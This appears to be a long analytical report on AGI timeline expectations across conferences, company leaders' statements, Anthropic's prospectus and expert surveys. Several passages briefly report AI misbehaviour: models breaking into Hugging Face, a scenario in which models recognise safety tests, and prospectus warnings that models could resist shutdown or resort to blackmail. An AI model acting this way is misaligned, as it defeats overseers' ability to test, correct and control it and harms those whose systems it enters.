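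The fullest account is *What I Saw Around The Curve* (2025) by Eli Pariser, who wrote *The Filter Bubble*. Pariser reports broad agreement that progress would continue to accelerate. A senior official from one frontier laboratory said that AI wrote 90% of the code at one such company. Another attendee told Pariser that this figure was misleading, because laboratories are unusually good at adapting models to their own well-specified work. People generally thought that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help, was still some time away, "possibly just a few years, possibly much longer".

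Sayash Kapoor argues that AI is a "normal technology" that society will absorb gradually. In one session he looked for common ground with *AI 2027*'s lead author, whose scenario has AI rapidly taking over its own development. They agreed that the length of coding task AI could do independently might quadruple within a year. They disagreed about recursive self-improvement, which Kapoor's side thought was a long way off if it ever came. Pariser came away thinking people often mistake the "normal technology" view for a prediction of slow progress.

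The organisers also put up boards where attendees could record their opinions with pins. One board asked how important AI would be on a scale where 8 stood for inventions like cars, electricity and the internet, 9 for fire or agriculture, and 10 for the rise of the human species. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Bending the Curve*, counted dozens of votes, most of them around 10 and only one in the 8s. The board's creator later commented that he had placed the pin in the 8s himself as an example, wrongly expecting some people to vote that low. Some attendees may have followed the pins already on the board, but their choice to spend a weekend at a conference about transformative AI probably explains most of the result.

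Mowshowitz noticed that many of the people with the shortest timelines became less confident during 2025. They had expected drastic change in 2027 or 2028 and now expected it several years later, though others kept the earlier dates. This fits with Pariser's report, because people can expect progress to accelerate and still expect drastic change later than they once did.

Later that month Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. He thought agents still lacked too many abilities to replace an employee, such as continuing to learn from experience. Many people treated the interview as a blow to the industry's optimism. Karpathy wrote afterwards that his timelines were five to ten times more pessimistic than those at a typical San Francisco AI party, but still optimistic compared with those of a growing number of sceptics.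 A decade from 2025 is 12 years earlier than 2047, the date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, although the definitions differ.

### NeurIPS 2025

About 24,500 people attended NeurIPS in San Diego that December. *My Trip to NeurIPS 2025* (2025), an attendee's account, gives the number as 29,000, which may include a second site in Mexico City. A reporter who interviewed 50 attendees would have spoken to only about one in 500.

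Journalists came back with different impressions. TechRadar's *AGI is a pipe dream until we solve one big problem* (2025) claims that researchers there "all agreed" that making current models bigger no longer brought meaningful returns. It names no researchers and doesn't say how many its writer spoke to, so it is weak evidence even that the view was common. Hemmadi reported for the Canadian news site The Logic that the talk in the hallways was about how AI systems work and how to improve them (*Nobody is talking about a bubble at the world's biggest AI research conference*, 2025). Alex Reisner of The Atlantic heard many people speak about AI in grand terms. In his article, as Landymore relates in *Fear and Loathing* (2025), he asked whether they were taking AI's risks seriously or fantasising about science-fiction scenarios.

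All three could have been right about the people they met. At company parties and job fairs, recruiters and researchers talked mostly about agents and reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful answers. A researcher could easily spend the week discussing these topics without giving an opinion on AGI. If a journalist asked her about AGI, her answer wouldn't show how often she thought about it.

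Reisner also reported that only two of the 5,630 posters had AGI in their titles. This is weak evidence that AGI mattered little to most attendees, because titles usually describe a method or a result. Very few papers on tumours, for example, have "a cure for cancer" in theirs. The posters also couldn't have shown how researchers reacted to GPT-5, because authors had submitted their papers by the middle of May, nearly three months before OpenAI released the model.

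The other number came from an informal poll of 115 people, more than a quarter of whom didn't know what AGI stood for. This was almost certainly Gao's poll, since he repeated his experiment at the conference with exactly 115 people. The year before, 37% hadn't known. More researchers may have heard of AGI by then, but with such small samples a drop of about ten percentage points could easily be chance. Gao also noticed that people's enthusiasm for answering depended on who was with him.

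Over roughly the same months, Gao found a clearer change in public opinion than at the conference. In mid-2025 he paid a polling company to describe superhuman AI to Americans and ask whether it would ever be possible, and 25% said yes. About half a year later, 35% did. The company's terms don't allow him to name it, so others can't easily check its methods. But if the polls are roughly right, more of the public came to believe AGI was possible while commentators were describing growing doubt among experts.

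### The Curve in October 2026

Pariser returned to The Curve a year later and heard much shorter timelines. The guests again included researchers, laboratory executives, safety activists, funders, politicians, journalists and a few science-fiction writers. In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, Pariser (2026) describes a friendly atmosphere with "a strong, dark current of fear and dread bordering on panic" beneath it. He thought OpenAI's disclosure in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face was a turning point. One laboratory leader told the conference that the episode had substantially increased his fear of losing control of AI.

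A panel on recursive self-improvement opened with a scenario for 2027 in which, early in the year, AI agents write most of a laboratory's code while people design the experiments. By mid-year, the agents run most experiments and people read summaries. By the end of the year, the agents set the research agenda, and safety tests are unreliable because the models recognise them. Most of the people Pariser spoke to seemed to accept this timeline. They thought the process would begin in earnest within three to six months unless something changed, whereas in 2025 he had heard that it might be years away.

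Another panel's premise was that companies would be selling clearly superhuman AI by the third quarter of 2027, including better-than-Nobel-level advice at prices most people in rich countries could afford. The organisers evidently considered this plausible enough to build a session on, though people can discuss a scenario without thinking it likely. A friend of Pariser's at a major laboratory said that the companies had plans for keeping AI under control for the next 14 months, but that nobody had a reasonable plan for the period after that.

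Helen Toner, who runs a research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, was more cautious. In 2025 she had argued that AI's abilities might always be "jagged", or uneven. This time she tried to define a "minimum viable superintelligence", a system that could handle many kinds of input, work alone for long periods and keep learning. It would be enormously powerful even if it stayed jagged. She thought building one wouldn't take an extraordinary breakthrough and expected it "soon", which Pariser gives as "maybe 5-10 years". Her estimate is for superintelligence, not AGI. At this one conference, "soon" could mean anything from the following year to 2036.

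The same person wrote both reports, so a change between them is less likely to come from a new reporter's temperament. But Pariser warns that he saw only a small part of the event and that his own interests influenced what he noticed. Much of the conference was also under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not say who said it, so readers can't tell whether "most people" means laboratory staff, activists or journalists. People who attended in 2025 may have changed their minds, or more people who expect AGI soon may have come in 2026. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two guest lists.

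Concern seems to have spread well beyond a weekend in Berkeley. By Pariser's account, more than 1,300 employees and leaders of the top laboratories had signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to make it possible to deliberately slow automated AI development. Their signatures show that they think this development could come soon enough to prepare for, though signing didn't commit them to a date.

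### Is the Berkeley safety community an echo chamber?

Some critics attribute the dread in Berkeley to how its AI safety researchers live. In November 2026 The New York Times profiled the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit with eight employees that looks for mathematical ways to predict what an AI system will do. According to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, which retold the article at length, most of ARC's employees think people have only months or years left as the most intelligent beings on Earth. Mike Winer, a physicist at ARC, estimates about a 50% chance that people will lose control of powerful AI within five years and a 22% chance that most people will die as a result.

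The critics, whom Antena 3 doesn't name, call the community an echo chamber because its members share houses, work in the same building and make the same gloomy predictions. In Winer's experience, the people who understand the technology best are the most frightened. In an earlier Antena 3 article, *Clădirea de birouri unde „pesimiștii AI” se adună pentru a prezice Apocalipsa*, other researchers in the city rejected the label "doomer". Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, called himself and his colleagues optimists but not fools, and still gave AI a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, dismissed such warnings, arguing that no single model had rapidly pulled away from the rest and become godlike.

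The critics are right that ten similar forecasts from housemates may rest on very little evidence, as in an information cascade. But housemates also share evidence, and their forecasts can still be correct. Sacks's objection has a different weakness, since most of these researchers were warning about what might happen over the next several years. The absence of a sudden leap so far counts against the fastest scenarios but is little evidence for or against slower ones.

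Winer's reply is harder to assess because people choose what to become experts in. According to Antena 3, he began to fear AI in early 2023, when he was about to start a job in string theory. After several months of distress, he phoned a mental health counsellor and a childhood friend who worked at ARC, and he moved to California in 2024. If many of his colleagues also began studying AI after coming to fear it, expertise and fear would go together in Berkeley even if studying AI frightened nobody.

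Researchers elsewhere know a lot about AI but seem less worried. At ICLR in 2025, Gao asked 21 people for their "p(doom)", or probability of an AI catastrophe. The median answer was 10% and the average was 18.7%, both well above the less than 1% that, according to Antena 3, professional forecasters give for human extinction. Winer's 22% covers only the next five years, so comparing it directly with these figures understates how high it is. However, the sample was tiny, and people use "p(doom)" for different outcomes. Winer could answer that the people most familiar with the most advanced systems work at the frontier laboratories, where some employees have seen models that most conference-goers haven't. His claim is plausible for a few of those insiders but unproven for experts in general.

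The New York Times article also describes a visitor from outside this community, Reese Pathak, a postdoctoral statistician at the University of California, Berkeley. He had spent weeks going through hundreds of new mathematical results from OpenAI, including some on problems he had worked on. He told Winer that AI was solving in hours problems he had expected to spend years on, and he wondered what academic life would look like in a few years. Pathak is only one person, and he had come to ARC to hear about its work. But living in shared houses can't explain his worry, which came from results in his own field, some of them already beyond his ability to follow.

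### How quickly does the mood follow results?

Pathak reacted within weeks. The response to GPT-5 was about as fast, with The Atlantic calling it a modest improvement a month after its release. People can apparently revise their views quickly when they can try a system or examine its work themselves.

A conference's formal programme changes much more slowly. *My Trip to NeurIPS 2025* estimates that most of the research on show was half a year out of date because of the time it takes to publish. NeurIPS 2026, which opens in Sydney on December 6 with further sites in Paris and Atlanta, has a similar delay. NeurIPS (2026) announced 102 workshops on August 10, chosen from proposals written well before then. Of the 48 in Sydney, 12 have agents or "agentic" in their titles and none has AGI. These titles are a fair guide to what organisers wanted to work on in the first half of 2026, but not to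 what attendees will think in December.

Sometimes the mood at a meeting doesn't follow the latest results. Google released Gemini 3 shortly before NeurIPS 2025, and a TechRadar article acknowledged its strong performance but still described researchers as convinced that scaling had reached its limit. The researchers may have thought one good model was too little evidence, or the writer may have sought out sceptics. Sutskever's 2024 talk also came after o1 had shown one way to improve models without more training text, and his audience could have found the talk encouraging or discouraging.

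The Curve is held too infrequently to measure precisely how long its mood takes to respond to events. The mood darkened between October 2025 and October 2026. In that year, METR's longest measured time horizon roughly doubled in a single update, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and laboratories gave more of their own research to AI. Any of these could have caused the change, as could the fears of the people who chose to attend. Organisers could learn more by asking everyone at registration by which year they think AGI has a 10% and a 50% chance of arriving, and asking the same people again a few months later.

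## What do company leaders tell investors and officials about AGI?

Leaders of AI companies reach much larger audiences than the guests at The Curve, and they speak under their own names. Between January 2025 and November 2026, they variously told the public that AGI had arrived, was a year or two away, or was five to ten years away. The value of their companies depends partly on when AGI arrives.

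| Date | Speaker | Setting and audience | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Personal blog, general public | OpenAI knows how to build AGI |
| January 2026 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Davos, executives and officials | AI may be better than people at everything in one to two years, or a little longer |
| January 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Same session | AGI is five to ten years away |
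| March 2026 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Lex Fridman's podcast | AGI exists, if it means an AI that can build a billion-dollar company |
| Spring 2026 | Greg Brockman, OpenAI | Big Technology interview | AGI will arrive within the next couple of years |
| May 2026 | Jack Clark, Anthropic | Axios interview | By the end of 2028, AI can probably build a better version of itself |
| June 2026 | Amodei | Essay for policymakers | "Powerful AI" could arrive in one to two years |
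| September 2026 | Amodei | Essay for the industry and governments | Companies must slow down so that safety work can catch up |
| November 2026 | Amodei | Second part of that essay, for legislators | The law should limit how fast AI can improve itself |

### The main statements

Altman wrote in a blog post called *Reflections* that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", and that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. He gave no date for AGI. Two weeks later, amid rumours of a breakthrough, he complained on X about the hype. He wrote that OpenAI hadn't built AGI and wouldn't release it the next month, and that people should cut their expectations a hundredfold.

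At Davos, the World Economic Forum's annual meeting, politicians and executives could compare the heads of two AI laboratories directly. According to the Forum's transcript, the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, began by reminding Amodei of his forecast that a model would match Nobel laureates across many fields by 2026 or 2027. He replied that the forecast wouldn't turn out to be far off. He expected AI to write the code and do more and more of the research for the next generation of AI, so each generation would arrive sooner. He thought that within six to twelve months, a model might be doing most or all of a software engineer's work. Making chips and training models would still take time, so the whole process could last a few years, but he found it hard to see how it could take longer.

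Hassabis stood by his forecast of an even chance that a system with all human cognitive abilities will exist by the end of the decade. Later in the session he put his timeline at five to ten years, a range that starts just after the decade ends. He agreed that AI was already speeding up coding and mathematics, where people can quickly check an answer. Chemists may have to make a compound to find out whether a prediction about it is right. He thought AI might still lack one or two ingredients needed to come up with new questions and theories, and he counts working robots as part of AGI. Amodei thought they disagreed mainly about how soon AI could take over the coding that improves AI.

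Both men said they would prefer slower progress. When Minton Beddoes told Amodei that he could just slow down, Amodei answered that rival countries were building the same technology and that an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. He wanted the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China. He said the pace would then be up to him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could agree on it.

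Some of these statements changed in press reports. In the Forum's transcript, Hassabis wished for a slower pace than even his own timeline implied, so that society could get the transition right. Hindustan Times' *WEF 2026* (2026) quoted him as claiming, "Even my timelines say we can get this right societally". The transcript is machine-generated and may contain errors, but its version makes more sense, because he went on to say that this would require coordination. The article seems to have misplaced a full stop, which made his wish for more time read as a reassurance.

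Anthropic's leaders made further forecasts that spring. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), co-founder Clark said it was more likely than not that, by the end of 2028, someone could ask an AI system to make a better version of itself and it would do so entirely alone. In June, Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay about what governments should do. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wrote that "Powerful AI", which he also calls "a country of geniuses in a data center", could arrive within one to two years. He had given the same interval in January, so the later end of his range had moved from early to mid-2028.

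Amodei argued in the essay that the effect of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on cybersecurity had proved AI's strategic importance, and that biological risks might soon follow. He wanted a government agency with the power to block dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground aircraft.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On September 12, 2026, Amodei went further in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" and asked the whole industry to slow down. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, suggest that the essay began a new phase in the debate about AI. As their title implies, rivals who agree to hold back a product may break competition law, even for safety reasons.

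Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* summarises the argument that AI is advancing too quickly, partly because AI now helps to build it, and that the companies aren't fully in control, as the break-in at Hugging Face had shown. Amodei proposed that companies first let independent evaluators work inside them, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what others did. Laboratories in the United States and other democracies would then coordinate, and eventually so would governments, including China's. The same month, he warned that within six to twelve months AI could be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet.

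Altman, Hassabis and xAI founder Elon Musk expressed support, but President Trump rejected a slowdown. Altman also promised to admit independent evaluators. OpenAI had announced at least some form of the arrangement by early December, according to Mowshowitz's weekly round-up.

Amodei published the second part on November 30. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he proposed that companies assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally, and that the government be able to block a model that fails independent tests. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. This would limit the pace of recursive self-improvement and give people time to examine each generation. He also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its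 security and alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend.

He still opposed a full pause, which he called infeasible and undesirable. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who joined Senator Bernie Sanders in proposing a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, replied that slowing down wasn't enough. Romero found that interpretations of the September essay ranged from a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's share sale to a proposal far too weak for the danger.

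### What people discuss at investor events

Speakers at investor events in 2026 seem to have said much less about AGI than these statements might suggest. About 6,500 investors, entrepreneurs and executives attended HumanX, a four-day conference in San Francisco in April. The AFP news agency's report on the conference, which Newsmax carried, is mostly about jobs and doesn't mention AGI. An advertisement at the entrance read "Stop hiring humans". Speakers predicted great disruption but reassured workers that judgement, communication and teamwork would become more valuable.

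Two years after Huang claimed that nobody should have to program, Andrew Ng, who founded the training company DeepLearning.AI, predicted that people would remember the claim as some of the worst career advice ever given. A month before Ng's prediction, Huang had complained that other people's predictions about AI had scared students away from radiology.

The news site The Information held AI Agenda Live in September. In *What I Learned From AI Agenda Live*, Palazzolo lists interviews with leaders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, the investment firm Blackstone and several software companies. The site tagged her article "AI price wars", which suggests that prices came up, though a tag is weak evidence of the day's main topics.

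Newcomer, a newsletter about start-ups and venture capital, hosted the Cerebral Valley AI Summit in November, the same week as global cyberattacks and Huang's forced resignation from Nvidia. None of Newcomer's summaries of the 13 onstage conversations mentions AGI. Guillermo Rauch of the software company Vercel described customers mixing small and large models to cut costs. Ali Ghodsi, who runs the data company Databricks, said much the same. He also worried that the AI industry had lost a financial backstop, because Huang had been quick to support companies when investors hesitated.

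A vote among investors on when they expect AGI would be useful, especially if organisers repeated it every year. The only audience vote Newcomer recalls is from 2025, when attendees chose the search company Perplexity as the one they would most like to bet against. Perplexity's chief executive returned this year and told them they had been wrong.

Most of the Cerebral Valley speakers ran companies that supply the frontier laboratories, buy from them or compete with them. None worked at one, although Igor Babuschkin had co-founded xAI. They had products to sell that year, so their silence on AGI doesn't show that investors think it is far away. Some made very large claims without using the term. Robert Wachen, whose company makes AI chips, predicted the largest growth in white-collar work in history, with AI agents doing the work. Brendan Foody, who hires professionals to help train models,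 said the market for this was limited by how many tasks people could still do better than the models.

A few speakers openly discussed how the industry should talk about job losses. At Cerebral Valley, the investor Hemant Taneja argued that it should talk less about them and more about "abundance" if it wanted public support. Al Gore, the former US vice president, had already complained about this kind of messaging at HumanX. He wanted a plan for people whose office jobs would disappear, and he suspected that others avoided the subject because it might reduce enthusiasm for the technology.

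### Reasons to think the statements sell

Predicting that AGI is near helps a company raise money. At Davos, Minton Beddoes asked Amodei about Anthropic's new funding round and fears that companies without a rich parent like Google might not last until they earned enough revenue. He replied that more computing power makes models more capable, that more capable models earn more, and that Anthropic's revenue was growing tenfold a year. An investor who believes this, and also expects AI to surpass people at everything within two years, can justify almost any price for the shares.

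Predicting that AGI is near also helps with hiring, since a researcher who thinks the decisive years are close has a reason to join a laboratory now. Warnings about safety can attract people too. In the second part of his essay, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wrote that many recruits had joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. He asked them to tell the companies they turned down why, so that those companies would copy the practice.

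If officials expect AGI soon, they have to act quickly, and they are likely to consult the few companies that understand the most advanced systems. Some of the resulting policies could also help those companies. For example, stopping chip sales to China would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors whether or not AGI is close.

Even a frightening statement can work as advertising, because a product dangerous enough to threaten humanity must also be very capable. When Amodei published an essay on AI's risks early in 2026, Quartz similarly described it as both a threat assessment and a "positioning statement".

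Barkett's study, *The Compulsory Imaginary*, found several persuasive patterns in essays that Altman and Amodei published in 2024, and the Davos transcript contains the same ones. Amodei said it was always hard to know when something would happen, then gave a forecast. He said powerful AI had been inevitable since people began working with fire. He described grave risks but called himself an optimist, and he expected companies led by researchers, like his and Hassabis's, to succeed. This is suggestive, but someone who sincerely held these beliefs and was unsure of the date might talk much the same way.

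Altman's post is a fair example of what Belsunces Gonçalves calls deep hype, since he promised AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" without a definition or a date that anyone could check. Brockman's claim to be 70 to 80% of the way to AGI is another. Amodei's forecast about software engineers is not deep hype, because anyone will be able to check it in January 2027.

Gary Marcus told an audience at the Royal Society that AI researchers had been promising for 25 years to solve the remaining problems the next year with a little more data, R&D World reported. But people can sincerely repeat such a promise for decades, so his objection is more about accuracy than honesty.

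### Reasons to think the statements inform

Company leaders know things that outsiders don't. When Brockman said AGI was a couple of years away, OpenAI had reportedly just finished pre-training a model codenamed Spud, which he said contained about two years of research. He also described a physicist who had worked on a problem for some time, then gave it to a model and had a solution 12 hours later. Listeners couldn't check either claim, and Brockman was promoting a product they would soon be able to buy.

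Companies sometimes publish figures that only they can supply. In June, Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro wrote that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, now produced more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Fortune (2026) adds that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as they had before 2025. These figures are useful evidence of how Anthropic works but weaker evidence that AGI is near, because eight times as much code may not mean eight times as much research progress.

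The leaders also disagree with one another. Hassabis gives a date several years later than Amodei's, which he would have little reason to do if they were only promoting their companies. However, Google funds Hassabis's laboratory, so he depends less than Amodei on impressing outside investors, which could explain his later date. The gap may also reflect their work. Anthropic has concentrated on coding, where progress has been fastest, while Hassabis is best known for applying AI to science, where experiments take time.

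Requests for a slowdown are harder to explain as salesmanship, at least when they cost the company something. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. Revenue had grown 45% in three months, which he considered slow for Anthropic and blamed partly on its models falling behind those of its rivals. If he is right, delaying the next model by six weeks could be expensive. But the delay might also prevent a costly accident, and outsiders can't tell when work on the model would have started without it.

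Most of Amodei's other proposals would also bind his competitors. A general slowdown would hurt Anthropic less than slowing down alone, and might even help it by preserving its lead over smaller laboratories. But his June proposals would cover only developers that use more than 10^25 calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, so they don't look like an attempt to burden newcomers with paperwork.

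Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or much of its lead, for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short run, but he thinks that at other times it doesn't, or has little choice.

### Private and public statements

If executives exaggerate in public, their private messages should be more sceptical. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company in 2024 over its move away from its charitable origins, and both sides have since published old emails. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that someone other than Google should do it first. In January 2016, Ilya Sutskever argued that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to building AI, in case someone unscrupulous used it. In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman objected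 to Musk's terms for a new company because they might give him absolute control of AGI.

The founders were therefore arguing about who would control AGI five years before ChatGPT, when they had little to sell. This is good evidence that they didn't invent the idea to please later investors, but much weaker evidence of whether they now believe the dates they give. The emails may also be slanted, since Altman was writing to a potential donor in 2015 and each side in the lawsuit chose emails that helped its case.

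The emails also show that the founders thought carefully about appearances. Shortly before OpenAI's launch, Musk urged them to announce $1 billion in funding, because a figure like $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. They announced that amount, but OpenAI later disclosed that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The founders evidently believed in their goal and were still willing to give the public a misleading impression of their resources.

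### Timing

Executives' statements about AGI often come close in time to fundraising. About sixteen days after publishing *Reflections*, Altman announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres, at the White House. The day before the announcement, he had told people to cut their expectations. Readers could cite the post as evidence of salesmanship or his call for lower expectations as evidence of restraint.

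Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus for a public share sale. Three days later, Clark and Favaro published their essay warning that AI might soon improve itself without meaningful human involvement. Amodei published his September essay six weeks before Anthropic filed the prospectus publicly, and he published the essay's second part 11 days after appearing at the Nasdaq exchange ahead of the sale.

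These dates are less suspicious than they look because Anthropic was raising money so often. The Davos session took place during a funding round, and the draft filing, the public filing and the Nasdaq appearance followed. More than half the days in 2026 fall within a month of one of these four events, so a statement made on a random day would probably have been close to one. The September essay falls outside those periods.

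One useful check is whether a speaker's forecast changes when the company needs money. Amodei's has been fairly steady. He expected Nobel-level AI by 2026 or 2027 when he spoke in Paris in early 2025, and gave one to two years both at Davos and in June. He doesn't seem to adjust the date for each funding round, though a company that is always raising money would also have a reason to keep its story consistent.

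### Anthropic's prospectus

American law lets people who buy shares in a public offering sue over important false statements in the prospectus, even if the company didn't intend to mislead them. A forecast on a podcast carries much less legal risk. If executives' public claims about AGI are mostly for show, we would expect lawyers to have left them out of the prospectus or weakened them.

The cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, gives the company's purpose as developing "advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" and doesn't mention AGI. The company uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times in the document, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), but warns that it can't assure investors it will achieve that purpose.

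Anthropic's prospectus warns of a danger similar to the one Amodei has described, but without a deadline. In September he predicted that within six to twelve months AI would be able to lead a swarm that takes over the internet. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that in the prospectus, Anthropic considers it possible that its models will develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, which could harm its business. Lawyers would probably have advised leaving out a date even if Amodei were certain of his forecast, since a date is easy to prove wrong.

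Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing. SpaceX, which owns xAI, used 38 of more than 250 when it went public in June. Anthropic warns that its models could resist being shut down or resort to blackmail, and that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Listing a risk helps protect a company if that risk comes true, so these warnings aren't strong evidence of fear. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list many risks. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger in the filing to sound like a normal company.

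According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic kept its largest economic claims, arguing that AI could change the world economy more than electricity, the internet or even industrialisation. The draft contained no figure for spending on safety, though Anthropic had said separately that safety work received about 6% of the computing power for its AI research in a sample week in July.

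Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic also lists the reputation of its chief executive, Amodei, as a risk. His forecasts therefore matter commercially whether or not he means them to.

At Davos, Amodei said Anthropic's revenue had gone from $1 billion to $10 billion in 2025. Revenue for that year was $4.6 billion in the company's prospectus, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. Amodei was probably describing the annual rate the company had reached by December, a common measure among start-ups. But he called it revenue, so anyone who heard only his talk would have thought Anthropic had earned more than twice as much as it had.

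The prospectus is closer to what Amodei has said about how AI will advance. At Davos he said he expected AI systems to build better AI systems, and he called this the biggest thing to watch over the coming year. Mowshowitz identifies the same process, "closing the loop", as the core of the business plan in the filing, where Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. The company has repeated the main reason for Amodei's short timeline in a document over which investors can sue. This is the best evidence that he means what he says about the process, although it can't confirm his dates.

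Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators but won't slow its development alone, because it thinks other measures have to apply across the industry. Amodei gave Minton Beddoes much the same answer in January. The six-week delay he announced in November is a small exception.

Anthropic has also committed to pay about $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of these agreements. Its leaders must expect enormous growth in demand for AI to have signed them, but that growth could come even if AGI takes much longer than Amodei predicts.

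## Who expects AGI soon, who doubts it, and why do the groups differ?

Most AI researchers who answer surveys expect AGI much later than Amodei does. The public tends to expect slower progress than the experts, and people who work on the most advanced systems tend to give the earliest dates. Those insiders may know more than everyone else, or they may have taken their jobs because they already expected AGI soon. Pollsters have asked about AGI timelines for about two decades, at first mostly by questioning people at conferences.

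### Polls taken at conferences

Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* describes several of these early polls, including one at AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College held fifty years after the workshop that gave AI its name. The organisers asked the researchers there when, at the earliest, machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 50 chose "more than 50 years", another 50 chose "never", and only nine expected it within 25 years.

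Three years later, 21 people at AGI-09, a conference for researchers trying to build AGI, answered a paper survey that wasn't anonymous. Their median answer for when a machine would have an even chance of passing the Turing test, by conversing as convincingly as a person, was 2040. For research worthy of a Nobel Prize, it was 2045. At the Winter Intelligence Conference in 2011, 35 people gave a median of 2050 for human-level AI. The 2006 and 2009 polls surveyed different people, and simulating "every aspect" of intelligence is a harder test than holding a conversation. AI didn't advance nearly enough between those two polls to explain the difference in their results.

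Müller and Bostrom then surveyed four groups between November 2012 and May 2013, asking each when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The table gives each group's median year for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of this happening.

| Group | Answered | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
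| Two AGI conferences in Oxford | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The AGI delegates' median date for a 50% chance was eight to ten years earlier than the other groups'. They were also the most likely to respond, making up a fifth of the people invited but 42% of the responses. Some may have responded partly out of courtesy, because Müller and Bostrom had hosted the conferences. The combined median of 2040 matches the AGI delegates' median and is earlier than any other group's, so giving the four groups equal weight would probably have produced a later date.

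The groups disagreed more about what would happen next. Assuming such a machine existed, the median delegate gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within another 30 years, while the median estimate among the most-cited authors was 50%.

These answers also allow a rough test of MacKenzie's certainty trough, his idea that people committed to a technology are surer about it than the people who produce the knowledge. The delegates' 10% and 90% years were 43 years apart, the narrowest range of the four groups, which fits his idea. But the most-cited authors, who had produced much of the field's knowledge, had a range of only 46 years, compared with 57 for the philosophy conference and 73 for the Greek association. Each range is the difference between a group's median answers, so it is only weak evidence of how certain each person was.

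Only seven of the 170 respondents ticked "never" when asked when the chance would reach 50%, whereas 41% of the voters at AI@50 had chosen "never". The easier definition probably explains some of the difference. Sceptics may also have refused to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI for decades, called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. To check whether other sceptics were missing, Müller and Bostrom sent personal emails to 28 randomly chosen people who hadn't answered. Three replied, and two of them gave dates earlier than their group's median. These replies are no evidence that many sceptics were missing, but the other 25 people didn't reply.

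### Surveys of conference authors

AI Impacts tries to avoid depending on who attends a meeting by inviting everyone it can reach who has published at leading AI conferences to take its surveys. In 2016, respondents gave an even chance that HLMI, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, would exist by 2061. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gave nearly the same date, 37 years away in 2059, though the paper on the next survey implies 2060. The 2023 survey gave 2047, and the December 2024 survey gave 2042, reducing the expected wait from 45 years in 2016 to 18.

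Most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and OpenAI released ChatGPT between them. AI Impacts also went from surveying authors from two conferences in 2022, when 738 people answered, to authors from five conferences and a journal in 2023, when 2,778 answered. Some of the shift could come from the new respondents. But the 2024 survey drew on the same six venues as the 2023 one, and its predicted date was five years earlier still.

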